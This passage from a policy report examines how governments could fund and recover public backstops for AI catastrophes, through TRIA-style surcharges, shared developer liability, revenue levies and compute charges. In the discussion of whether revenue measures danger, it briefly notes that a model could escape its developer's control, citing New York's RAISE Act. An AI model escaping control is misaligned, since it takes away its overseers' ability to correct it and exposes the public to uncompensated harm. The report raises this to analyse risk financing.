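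The tax explanation can be checked against the corporate tax rate, which was 35% when Congress chose 140%. If every payer deducted the surcharge at that rate, $1.40 of surcharges would have cost the Treasury 49 cents in tax, leaving it with 91 cents for each dollar it had to recover. At today's rate of 21%, it would keep $1.11. The extra 11 cents would cover perhaps two or three years of interest, with little or nothing left to pay for the risk. Some payers are nonprofits or have no taxable profit, so the government would keep somewhat more than these figures.

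An AI surcharge would lose revenue the same way. If AI developers deducted it from income taxed at 21%, collecting $50 billion would raise only $39.5 billion net, and the government would need to collect about $63 billion to recover $50 billion, before interest. Congress could also forbid the deduction.

Terrorists don't pay the surcharge, so the 40% does not penalize whoever caused the loss. It is also a poor substitute for a premium, because the government receives it only if an attack happens and the formula requires repayment. In the last row of the table, the government bears $28.9 billion of losses and need not collect anything for the risk before or after the attack.

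### Two years apart

The amount the government must collect can depend on the year of an attack as well as its size. GAO compared a $40 billion attack in 2017 with an identical one in 2019 and found that the government would have had to collect $26.4 billion after the first and $30.8 billion after the second. The other figures in the table come from working backward through the formula.

| | Attack in 2017 | Attack in 2019 |
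|---|---|---|
| Industry retention, *R* | $33.5 billion | $37.5 billion |
| Insurers' own losses, *I* | about $14.6 billion | about $15.5 billion |
| Mandatory amount, *R* − *I* | about $18.9 billion | about $22.0 billion |
| Surcharges to collect, at 140% | $26.4 billion | $30.8 billion |
| Deadline | September 30, 2019 | September 30, 2024 |
| Time to collect, starting the next January | 1 year and 9 months | 4 years and 9 months |
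| Average per year | $15.1 billion | $6.5 billion |

The total is larger because the retention rose by $4 billion. With the 40% addition, that alone would have raised the surcharges by $5.6 billion. But insurers bore slightly more of the loss, partly because their share above the deductible rose from 17% to 19%, and this reduced the surcharges by about $1.2 billion.

The deadline has the opposite effect. Policyholders would have paid $4.4 billion more for the 2019 attack, but less than half as much each year, because they would have had three more years to pay. Nothing about the two attacks justifies the difference. Congress had set the deadlines as fixed calendar dates, so the time available shrank as each date approached and jumped when the next one applied. An AI scheme could avoid this by giving payers a set number of years from the date of the loss.

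### The law in December 2026

Congress meant TRIA to last three years and has extended it four times. It let the program lapse once, for 12 days in January 2015. The current law expires at the end of 2027.

The extensions have steadily moved losses from the government to the industry. In 2003, insurers had a deductible of 7% and the government paid 90% of losses above it. The deductible is now 20% and the government pays 80%. The retention rose in steps from $10 billion in 2003 to $37.5 billion in 2019. Since 2020 the Treasury has calculated it as the average of the industry's total deductibles over the previous three years, so it follows the size of the insurance market without a vote in Congress. The retention for 2026 is the $58.7 billion in the example, which is 20% of average premiums of $293.4 billion.

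Current law requires mandatory surcharges for any attack in 2024 or later to be collected by September 30, 2029. In the 2026 example, policyholders would therefore pay the $33.6 billion over two years and nine months, or about $12.2 billion a year.

A renewal is close. The U.S. Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) would extend the program to 2034 and move the recoupment deadlines back by seven years, without changing the formula:

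| Year of attack | Deadline under the bill |
|---|---|
| 2029 or earlier | September 30, 2031 |
| 2030 | 35% by September 30, 2031, and the rest by September 30, 2036 |
| 2031 or later | September 30, 2036 |

For the 2026 example, this would lengthen the collection period to four years and nine months and cut the annual cost to about $7.1 billion. The time for repayment would still depend on the year of the attack, with one year and nine months after an attack in 2029 and four years and nine months after one in 2031.

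The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on September 28, 2026. The House had passed a different version in June. The committee-approved text of that version would have raised the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million, starting in 2029. The House scheduled the Senate's bill for December 8, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings* (2026), and LegiList's record of the bill (2026) shows that it passed by 379 votes to 23. The record shows no presidential signature, so the 2027 expiry date remains in force until the president signs.

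Neither chamber's bill would introduce an up-front charge. No attack has been certified in 24 years, so policyholders have paid no surcharges, which may explain some of the scheme's popularity.

### Billing the industry

Under TRIA, the government recovers its money from policyholders because trying to collect from terrorists would be pointless. An AI system that caused a catastrophe would have a developer, and probably several competitors that make similar products. There are two models for charging these companies.

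Under Price-Anderson, the nuclear industry's layer consists of retrospective premiums, which are insurance payments due only after an accident. Every reactor operator must contribute, up to a fixed maximum per reactor, even if it had nothing to do with the accident.

Retrospective premiums and TRIA's surcharge are both collected after a loss. Nuclear operators' retrospective premiums help compensate victims and form part of the retention, the layer below the government's. TRIA's surcharge repays money the government has already spent. An AI scheme could use both, with developers first paying up to a fixed maximum and the state later recovering anything it paid above that.

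*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers must pay the rest. Friedman takes the idea from state guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover the claims of a failed competitor.

Each firm's share would be proportional to its riskiness:

firm's share = firm's risk score ÷ total risk score of all the paying firms

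Friedman suggests estimating the score from inputs such as training compute, the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) in a firm's models, and revenue from AI products. The article gives no method for weighting them. The proposal is meant to let a firm lower its share by becoming safer, as banks can with their deposit insurance assessments.

The three suggested inputs don't do this very well, because all of them measure size. A developer that spends six more months testing a model has the same compute and parameter count, and pays a smaller surcharge only if the delay reduces its revenue. Other inputs, such as the results of safety audits, could fix this if somebody could measure them reliably. Friedman puts at least as much weight on the incentive for firms to improve each other's safety. Firms that may have to pay for a rival's disaster have a reason to watch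 that rival, share safety tools with it and agree on common standards, and they know more about AI development than a regulator does.

Suppose firm A in the three-developer example causes a catastrophe, pays everything it can and still owes $50 billion. If the score depends only on revenue, firm B owes $37.5 billion and firm C owes $12.5 billion. If it depends only on compute, B owes $33.3 billion and C owes $16.7 billion. Either way, B and C each owe more than they earn in a year. C might well fail, leaving B with the whole debt. The nuclear scheme avoids this chain of failures by capping each firm's contribution, but a cap leaves some damage unpaid. With only three firms, a public layer would have to cover the remainder or give the survivors time to pay.

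Friedman acknowledges that making the culprit exhaust its own money first also has drawbacks. The rule keeps moral hazard low, because a firm loses everything before its competitors pay anything. But bankruptcy could disrupt useful safety work, or send a developer's staff and technology to a less careful owner. Friedman therefore considers starting the shared liability earlier, at a fixed sum or at a percentage of what the culprit could pay, or letting an official decide when it starts. The competitors' money could then be a loan that the culprit has to repay, to keep it careful.

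Friedman's proposal also depends on someone winning a case against the culprit. Friedman points out that if courts seldom hold developers liable, competitors have little reason to fear having to pay. Victims could also wait years for compensation while the case is litigated. TRIA requires only that the Treasury secretary certify the event before payments start. The state could combine the two approaches by paying victims once an official certifies the event, then using Friedman's shares to recover its money from the industry.

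| | TRIA surcharge | Nuclear retrospective premium | Friedman's shared liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Commercial policyholders | Reactor operators | Frontier developers other than the culprit |
| What starts it | The government pays for a certified attack | Damage exceeds the insurers' layer | The culprit can't pay, or damages pass another threshold |
| What it pays for | The government's past payments | Victims' losses | Victims' losses |
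| What sets each share | Insurance premiums | A fixed maximum per reactor | An estimate of riskiness |

### What an AI surcharge would attach to

A direct copy of TRIA would add the surcharge to insurance premiums. The law requires insurers to offer terrorism cover, so every business that pays TRIA's surcharge has at least had the chance to buy protection. No such rule exists for AI, and insurers have been writing AI exclusions into ordinary policies.

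Suppose the state wanted to recover $5 billion a year by charging only policies that specifically cover AI. If those policies brought in $1 billion a year in premiums (an invented figure), the surcharge would have to be 500%. Customers would cancel their policies, soon leaving no premiums to surcharge. The surcharge would also penalize businesses that had bought protection and exempt those that hadn't.

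Charging every policy that TRIA covers would be a much better way to raise money. Premiums on those policies totaled $319.2 billion in 2024, so raising $5 billion a year would take a surcharge of 1.6%, and no AI company's failure would shrink that base much. But the surcharge would also make a bakery pay for a catastrophe it didn't cause, even if its own policy excludes AI losses.

The obvious answer is to copy TRIA's requirement that insurers offer terrorism cover and apply it to AI, so that insurers would have to remove their AI exclusions for any customer willing to pay. Insurers would resist unless the public backstop started paying at a low enough level of losses to protect them, which is the bargain they accepted for terrorism.

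The list of policies TRIA covers would also need to change. It excludes professional liability and commercial car insurance, according to GAO, and claims over bad automated advice or faults in self-driving vehicles would naturally fall under those policies. The Treasury extended the program in 2016 to a new category of cyber liability insurance, but the government pays for a cyberattack only if it qualifies as terrorism, and an accident with an AI model would not qualify.

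Proposals for a public backstop for cyberattacks have run into the same problem. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, told the Treasury in May that the terrorism program doesn't suit cyber risk and that Congress should create a separate one. The proposed program keeps most of TRIA's parts, including a trigger based on total losses, a retention, a cap and recoupment. It would be limited to risks that insurers already cover, so the surcharge could be added to existing premiums. There isn't yet much of an insurance market like that for AI.

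The alternative is to bypass insurance and charge AI companies directly, based on their revenue or compute. This puts the cost closer to the source of the danger, but repaying the debt would then depend on an industry that has just had a catastrophe.

### Repaying $50 billion

In the three-firm example, suppose the state pays out the whole $50 billion layer and recovers it over ten years without interest. The industry would pay $5 billion a year, or 5% of its $100 billion revenue. Saving the same sum in advance would cost as much each year, but firms would have to pay even if no catastrophe occurred. Under recoupment, there is a 99% chance each year that firms take on no new debt.

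The 5% rate is based on all three firms surviving. If A caused the catastrophe and fails, and its $60 billion of revenue disappears, B and C must pay $5 billion a year out of $40 billion of revenue, a rate of 12.5%. B's payment rises from $1.5 billion to $3.75 billion, and C's rises from $0.5 billion to $1.25 billion.

That is a pessimistic case, since some of A's customers would probably move to B or C. If half of A's revenue moved, the base would be $70 billion and the rate 7.1%. If all of it moved, the rate would stay at 5%. But customers might also stop using AI for a while, or governments might ban the products that caused the loss. If B and C lost half their own revenue and gained none of A's, their rate would be 25%. Surcharges for terrorism losses don't have this problem, because businesses still need fire insurance after an attack, and some buy more.

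The loan's interest rate and repayment period matter nearly as much. At 4% interest, the annual payment is $6.2 billion, or 15.4% of B and C's revenue if A has gone. TRIA's present deadline would leave two years and nine months for repayment after an attack in 2026. On that timetable, B and C would owe $18.2 billion a year, or 45% of their revenue, even without interest or the 40% addition. A government that wanted to be repaid would have to give them longer, but each extra year would make it more likely that some of the firms paying did not exist when the catastrophe happened.

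The state could reduce the debt by first taking what it can from A, as Friedman's exhaustion rule would require. If A still had $20 billion after paying its retention, B and C would owe $30 billion, or 7.5% of their revenue for ten years. A's other creditors would want that $20 billion too, so the law would have to rank the state ahead of them before the catastrophe, when lenders could still adjust what they charged A.

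## Levies on AI revenue

A state could use AI revenue as the assessment base when it charges B and C after a catastrophe. It could also charge a percentage of AI revenue every year and save the money for a future loss. No government appears to do this, so this section draws on levies that governments created for other purposes, proposals to tax AI companies, and arithmetic on the three-firm example.

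A 0.5% levy on the industry's $100 billion of revenue raises $500 million a year. Firm A pays $300 million, B pays $150 million and C pays $50 million. The total equals the expected cost of the public layer only because the rate was chosen to match it.

The law could fix either the levy's rate or the total collected. Suppose B's revenue doubles to $60 billion and nothing else changes. With a fixed rate, B pays $300 million and the state collects $650 million. With a fixed total of $500 million, A and B each pay $231 million and C pays $38 million, so A saves $69 million a year because a competitor grew. A fixed total makes sense if the expected loss is still $500 million. If the danger grows as more people use AI, a fixed rate at least raises more money as revenue grows, though not necessarily the right amount.

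### How the levy differs from similar charges

A profit tax would currently miss some of the most important developers. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are unprofitable. A revenue levy would reach them, but it takes a larger share of profit from firms with thin margins. If C makes a profit of $500 million on its $10 billion of revenue, a $50 million levy takes 10% of that profit. If A makes a profit of $30 billion on its $60 billion of revenue, a $300 million levy takes 1%.

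A revenue levy can work like an insurance premium if the rate is high enough, but unlike an ordinary premium, it doesn't vary with how dangerous each firm is.

Digital services taxes also take a percentage of revenue. They usually apply to a list of older internet businesses, such as search engines, social media and online marketplaces, and the money goes into the general budget. Such a tax covers an advertisement next to an AI-written search result but might not cover a chatbot subscription.

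### Charges that governments already impose

Britain's digital services tax, introduced in 2020, took 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earned from British users. Only groups with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and more than £25 million from British users had to pay, and the first £25 million from British users was exempt. The law set no maximum bill, but a company with a very low profit margin on these services could choose a different calculation, which reduced its bill to zero if it made a loss. An AI levy that copied this relief could let loss-making AI companies pay nothing, which would remove the main advantage of taxing revenue instead of profit.

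Disputes over digital services taxes have mostly been about trade. France introduced a 3% tax in 2019, and the United States concluded that it discriminated against American companies and threatened tariffs on French goods. Canada passed its own 3% tax in 2024 and dropped it in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks. The leading AI developers outside China are mostly American, so a levy in any other country could provoke the same reaction. An American levy on American developers would avoid that problem.

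The European Union's Digital Services Act, which sets out the duties of online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for the cost of supervising them. The European Commission divides its costs among them, mainly according to each service's monthly users. Article 43 caps a company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year, although Insurance Journal (2025) describes that percentage as the fee itself. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

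Meta and TikTok sued over their fees for 2023, arguing that the method overcharged profitable companies and exempted loss-making platforms with many users, according to Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025). In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled, on procedural grounds, the decisions that set the fees. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained that the method for counting users was an essential part of the fee. The Commission should therefore have adopted it in a delegated act, a form of legislation that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block, instead of attaching it to the decision on each company. The judges found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and gave the Commission up to 12 months from when the judgments became final to correct the procedure.

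An AI levy would give companies much more reason to sue, because the sums would be larger and "AI revenue" is harder to count than users. Legislators could reduce that risk by defining AI revenue in the law itself. They should also avoid the European cap of 0.05% of profit. If the three example firms made a combined profit of $20 billion, that cap would limit their combined bill to $10 million a year, which is 2% of the layer's expected cost. A developer that made a loss would pay nothing, however many people used its models.

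New York has created a charge for frontier developers. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, firms must pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of the state office that administers the law if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the office has already opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such charge.

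The RAISE Act does not define the basis for each firm's share of the office's costs. If the office cost $15 million a year (an invented figure) and all three example firms qualified, C would owe $5 million under equal shares, $3 million under shares based on compute and $1.5 million under shares based on revenue. The office can write rules to settle this. Until it does, New York's charge is a revenue levy only in that revenue helps determine who pays. The charge covers only administration, and the act sets no money aside for victims of a catastrophe.

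The law bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it pays its share. This condition would be worth copying, because a firm that refuses to pay risks losing access to a major market.

### Proposals to tax AI companies

Several American politicians proposed new taxes on AI in 2026, but none of the proposals would reserve the money for catastrophe losses. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use taxes on technology companies to deal with job losses, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. The money would go to housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026).

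Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in stock. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, companies with more than $200 million of gross receipts from AI would give 50% of their equity to a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that would make yearly payments to Americans. The tax is on ownership, and AI revenue is used only to determine which companies owe it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, value the stake at about $7 trillion. That is far more than any public layer would need, though AI shares would be an even riskier reserve than ordinary shares.

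Bloomberg Law's *Alaska is a model for taxing AI as an extracted natural resource* comes closest to proposing a revenue levy. It argues for taxing businesses that earn revenue from AI models and investing the proceeds in a sovereign wealth fund, because the models depend on other people's data. Ramzanali also lists an AI revenue tax among the 34 options, separately from a token tax, a digital services tax and a tax on windfall profits.

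Academic work has linked AI taxes to catastrophic risk but has not proposed a fund for catastrophes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) counts catastrophic risk among the costs developers impose on others, and suggests that taxes on unusually high profits could be appropriate for it. The paper's suggested uses for AI taxes include retraining workers, compensating creators and paying for oversight.

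Faivre and Cen warn that a government can spend tax revenue on anything unless the law earmarks it. They also point out that the Senate can pass tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. A levy might therefore be easier to pass than the rest of a public backstop. But the Senate's rules restrict what a reconciliation bill can contain besides taxing and spending, so Congress could end up with a levy and no scheme for it to fund.

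### What counts as AI revenue

Auditors already check companies' total revenue, which makes revenue an easier base for a levy than tokens or robots. But it is hard to decide how much of that revenue comes from AI. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) describes governments struggling to define what an AI tax would apply to.

A legislature could avoid the problem by basing the levy on total revenue, the measure New York uses for its $500 million threshold. But if A in the example belonged to a group with $400 billion of revenue from all its businesses, the group would pay 91% of a fixed total instead of 60%. Most of that charge would fall on revenue from things like advertising and phones. A levy on AI revenue alone is fairer, but it has to handle at least five awkward cases.

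**AI inside a larger product.** Suppose a company sells office software for $20 a month, or $30 with an AI assistant, and 100 million people buy the $30 version. The law could count only the $10 difference, which gives $12 billion of AI revenue a year and a levy of $60 million. The company could then stop selling the $20 version, leaving no difference to measure. The rule also fails for search engines, whose users pay nothing.

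Faivre and Cen suggest relying on firms' own marketing. If the company advertised the whole package as an AI product, the levy could apply to all $36 billion and raise $180 million. This would discourage companies from exaggerating how much AI they sell, but they could also keep the AI and drop the word from their advertisements. The Sanders bill would force conglomerates to split off their AI businesses within 90 days. That is an extreme way to calculate a 0.5% levy, but it would produce a real price whenever the AI company sold to its former parent.

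**Models given away.** Some developers publish a model's weights (its parameters) for anyone to download and run, and may earn nothing from doing so. The law could charge any company that sells access to the model, and charge the developer for related income such as technical support. These charges would still miss everyone who runs the model on their own computers. Faivre and Cen mention that a tax aimed at profit-driven harms might exempt such models. An exemption is harder to defend for catastrophe losses, because a developer can't recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. A fixed fee for each large model released would fill some of the gap, but it wouldn't be a revenue levy.

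**Resale.** Many firms build an application on another company's model. Suppose a customer pays such a firm $100, and the firm pays the developer $40 for use of the model. At 0.5%, three possible rules give different results:

| Rule | Developer pays | Application firm pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge both firms on all their sales | $0.20 | $0.50 | $0.70 |
| Let the application firm deduct what it paid the developer | $0.20 | $0.30 | $0.50 |
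| Charge only the developer | $0.20 | Nothing | $0.20 |

The first rule counts $40 twice. It also favors large companies that make both the model and the application, since a single firm would pay only $0.50. The second rule, which works much like a value-added tax, removes this advantage. But the state would have to check the invoices of thousands of small firms, and much of the $60 that remains after the deduction may pay for ordinary software and customer service. Charging only developers is simplest because there are few of them, but it would encourage a developer with its own applications to split in two so that only the part selling the model owed the levy. Faivre and Cen warn about this kind of restructuring.

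The same double counting can happen further up the supply chain. The Sanders bill's definition of an AI business includes data centers and computing infrastructure as well as AI services. A revenue levy that used that definition could charge a data center on the $20 it received from the developer, the developer on its $40 and the application firm on its $100.

A levy on AI revenue doesn't cover models that a company uses but doesn't sell. A bank that trains a model only for internal use earns no AI revenue from it, and neither does a developer that uses an unreleased model for its own research. Faivre and Cen point out that taxing sales of access to models would encourage companies to build their own, though they doubt that many firms outside the industry would go to that expense to avoid a low tax.

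The law could levy a developer's use of its own models as if it had paid the market price. If a developer sells access for $10 per million tokens and uses a trillion tokens itself, that use would count as $10 million of revenue, and a 0.5% levy would come to $50,000. This method fails for a model that has never been on sale, because it has no market price. The state could use the cost of running the model instead, but the levy would then in effect be a compute charge.

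**Sales abroad.** Suppose $12 billion of B's $30 billion comes from customers in its home country. A levy on domestic sales costs B $60 million, while a levy on worldwide sales costs it $150 million. Digital services taxes generally use domestic sales. Doing so treats foreign and domestic developers alike, and B gains nothing by moving its headquarters. But a levy on domestic sales doesn't cover a model sold only in other countries, even though someone could use that model for a cyberattack on the home country.

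A levy on worldwide sales would cover that model if its developer were based in the country, but it would give the developer a reason to leave. Two countries might also charge for the same sale. Britain's digital services tax dealt with a similar overlap by excluding half the revenue from a marketplace transaction when the other party was in a country with a similar tax. Governments would need to agree on a rule like this for AI levies, which would be easier if they also agreed on which countries' victims each public layer compensates.

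### Whether revenue measures the danger

All these rules are meant to measure revenue accurately. That is worth the effort only if revenue is related to risk, or if the state has another reason to charge the firms that earn most.

Revenue is most plausibly linked to expected harm when the harm comes from a defect in a widely used model. If a faulty update disrupts every business that depends on the model, a developer with ten times as many customers may cause roughly ten times the damage. Revenue is then a reasonable but rough guide to *L* in the formula for expected harm, *n* × *p* × *L*, because it also depends on price. If a developer cuts its price by 90% and its customers use the model five times as much, its revenue halves while people's exposure to its mistakes may rise fivefold. Revenue also leaves out free users unless the developer earns money from them in another way, such as advertising.

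The risk of other catastrophes depends much less on sales. The RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that gives expert help with a biological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. It requires a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. A model could help a single customer make a weapon, and that customer might pay only $20 a month. A model could also escape control before it has any customers.

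New York's act covers risks from developing and storing a model as well as from selling it, and large frontier developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But a start-up with a very capable model and less than $500 million of revenue, including that of its affiliates, would not have to send those summaries or pay the charge. Revenue also tends to lag behind danger, because this year's sales come from models that developers have already released, while the most dangerous model may still be in training.

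Nobody can yet test how well revenue predicts catastrophic AI losses. If it predicts them poorly, some companies will pay for risk that others create. Suppose C's models account for half of the layer's expected cost, or $250 million a year. C pays $50 million, which is 20 cents for each dollar of loss it is expected to cause, while A and B together pay $200 million more than their own risk justifies.

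A better argument for using revenue is that it reflects ability to pay. A company with $60 billion of sales can usually pay $300 million, and it can do so in installments as its customers pay it. A large charge unrelated to sales could bankrupt a young developer before it sold anything. But revenue is also an imperfect measure of ability to pay, because a developer with large sales can have even larger costs. It would then have to pay the levy with its investors' money, and could not keep paying if they stopped investing.

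Faivre and Cen's general rule is that a tax meant to discourage harm should be on something close to the harmful activity, while one meant to raise or redistribute money can be on profits or revenue. By that standard, a revenue levy is a sensible way to share the cost of a public layer among firms that can afford it, but a poor way to charge for the risk of an unreleased model, which can be dangerous for months while adding nothing to its developer's levy.

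## Charges on training compute

A developer uses compute months before it has a model to sell, so a charge on training covers the unreleased models that a revenue levy misses. No government appears to collect such a charge. The evidence comes from proposals, tax theory, research into how efficiently developers train models, the American nuclear indemnity fee, and further calculations for the three-firm example.

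### What the charge counts

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the 10²⁶ threshold in New York's RAISE Act. Effective compute is that number multiplied by a factor that accounts for better algorithms. If today's methods need half as many operations as last year's for the same result, 10²⁶ operations today count as 2 × 10²⁶ of last year's.

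At $50 million per 10²⁶ operations, firms A and B in the example each pay $200 million a year and C pays $100 million. Compared with the 0.5% revenue levy, A pays $100 million less, B pays $50 million more and C pays twice as much. The rate is low relative to what the largest developers spend on compute. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The charge on a run of 10²⁶ operations would be about 0.5% of that.

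Most public argument about "compute taxes" concerns taxes on chips, data centers or tokens, not charges on training. A tax on chips or data centers charges the owner regardless of what the computing is for. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. At least three-quarters of a global chip tax would therefore have fallen on other owners, some of whom train frontier models and many of whom do not. A token tax charges for using a model, and Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* predicts that a compute tax would most likely take this form. A token tax would raise little from a dangerous model that its developer had finished training but hardly used.

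### Flat, threshold and rising rates

The example uses a flat rate. A threshold would exempt small runs and spare universities the paperwork. A rising schedule would charge more per operation for larger runs, on the theory that danger grows faster than compute.

Under these schedules, the charge on the same amount of compute can vary widely depending on how a firm divides it among models. Suppose firm A uses its whole year's compute on one model, firm B trains four equal models and firm C trains one. Each unit in the table is 10²⁶ operations.

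| Schedule | A: one run of 4 units | B: four runs of 1 unit | C: one run of 2 units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: $50 million per unit | $200 million | $200 million | $100 million | $500 million |
| Threshold: runs up to 1 unit are free, larger runs pay $50 million on every unit | $200 million | Nothing | $100 million | $300 million |
| Allowance: the first unit of each run is free, then $50 million per unit | $150 million | Nothing | $50 million | $200 million |
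| Rising: $50 million × units² | $800 million | $200 million | $200 million | $1.2 billion |

The threshold creates a cliff. A run of 1.05 units owes $52.5 million and a run of exactly 1 unit owes nothing, so a developer near the line will want to stop early. Stopping would cost it very little. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to put them all on one scale of capability. They model capability as

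*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms, and *k* is about 0.168. Going from 1.05 units to 1 lowers *C* by 0.008. The best models were gaining 0.55 a year, so the developer would save $52.5 million by giving up about five days of progress.

An allowance removes the cliff, since a company would owe only $2.5 million on a run of 1.05 units. But every run gets its own free unit, so B owes nothing. A single yearly allowance for each company would fix that.

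If the rate rises with compute, a developer has a reason to train several smaller models instead of one large one. Sammet and Wale considered this problem in a 2023 proposal to slow AI development by taxing training. Their tax multiplies a model's parameters by the size of its training data. This is close to a compute charge, because the rule of thumb for estimating training compute multiplies nearly the same quantities. They preferred a linear formula, partly because splitting the data into batches doesn't change the total tax.

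They also worried that a government might misjudge which models are dangerous. Suppose it sets a prohibitive fee of $1 trillion at the size it thinks is dangerous, and someone then reaches the same capability with half the parameters. A linear fee would fall to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive, but a steeply rising fee might fall by a factor of a million. A public layer needs a fee that developers will pay rather than one that stops them from training, but a steep schedule would be just as sensitive to mistakes about which models are dangerous.

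### Trout's disaster insurance program

Trout's 2024 AI Disaster Insurance Program is the most detailed proposal for a compute charge. Developers that train models above a threshold of effective compute would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the state would cover disasters too large for anyone to insure. It would deal with developers directly rather than through insurers. The program depends on a liability rule, proposed in Trout's companion paper, that would hold developers alone responsible for these disasters, whether or not they were at fault.

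The fee would come from a survey:

1. A government agency, such as the Department of Homeland Security, estimates how much harm each kind of disaster would do.
2. At regular intervals, perhaps yearly, it asks experts how likely each disaster is within a given time for a model trained with a given amount of compute. The experts include the developers themselves.
3. It turns the answers into a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey.
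4. A developer that wants to train a new frontier model must have taken part in the last survey, and may get a small discount for having taken part in several.

In the simplest version, the fee is the chance of a disaster times its cost. If the combined estimate for a run of 10²⁶ operations were a 0.1% chance of a $50 billion disaster, the fee would be $50 million, the same as under the flat rate in the example. If the experts thought a run twice as large was four times as likely to end in disaster, its fee would be $200 million. The survey would therefore also determine whether the rate should be flat or rise with the size of the run.

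Trout thinks a survey would be cheaper than leaving the estimates to government inspectors and would draw on what developers know. It would also be safer, because a developer could report that a risk has grown without revealing the technical secret behind its estimate.

Trout recommends spending the fees on AI projects in the public interest, especially safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they found useful, and the government would top up each project by a formula called quadratic financing:

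total funding = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + √*c*₃ + …)²,

where each *c* is one developer's contribution. If A and B each give a project $4 million and C gives $1 million, the project receives (2 + 2 + 1)², or $25 million, of which the government pays $16 million. If A gives $9 million alone, the government adds nothing. The formula favors research that several developers want, since each would otherwise wait for the others to pay. It is also easy to abuse. A could pass its $9 million through three affiliates in equal parts and collect an $18 million top-up, so Trout wants defenses against fraud and against developers that trade contributions.

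This use of the money makes the program a poor way to fund a public layer. The state would set the fee to cover expected losses but then spend the money, leaving no reserve. If a $50 billion loss occurred after five years, the three firms would have paid $2.5 billion, and the government would still have to borrow the full $50 billion. Trout also describes the program as a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm an activity does to other people. Such a tax can change behavior whatever the government does with the revenue. Trout notes that a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe, so a reserve would be pointless for those risks. It would still be useful for a $50 billion loss, and a government could adopt the survey while saving most of the fees.

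### Paying people to answer honestly

Developers asked how dangerous their own models are have an obvious reason to answer "not very". Trout's remedy is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004 for questions whose answers nobody can check. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

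score = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean. Respondents also receive a score for the accuracy of their predictions.

Suppose the agency asks 100 experts whether a training run of 10²⁶ operations has more than a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. Thirty answer yes, and each of them predicts that 35% of the experts will answer yes. The other 70 answer no, and each of them predicts that 15% will answer yes.

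| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 19% | +0.44 | −0.01 | +0.43 |
| No | 70% | 78% | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.19 |

At $10,000 a point, each expert who answered yes gains about $4,300 and each who answered no loses about $1,900. The gains and losses cancel out, and the agency could add a flat payment so that no expert loses money by taking part.

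The minority wins in this case, but nobody knew the totals in advance. An expert who thinks the risk is high expects 35% to answer yes, and if that is right, yes will score about +0.55 and no about −0.17. An expert who thinks the risk is low expects only 15% to answer yes, in which case no will score about +0.04 and yes about −0.13. Both therefore expect to do best by answering honestly. The method works because people sensibly treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think, so those who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than others predict.

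This works only if respondents expect most others to be honest and have nothing else to gain from lying. Developers do have something else to gain. If firm A's answers pulled the combined estimate down from 0.1% to 0.09%, A would save $20 million a year, far more than a few thousand dollars in survey payments. Trout suggests making the payments dramatically larger, or ignoring a developer's own answers when the agency calculates its fee.

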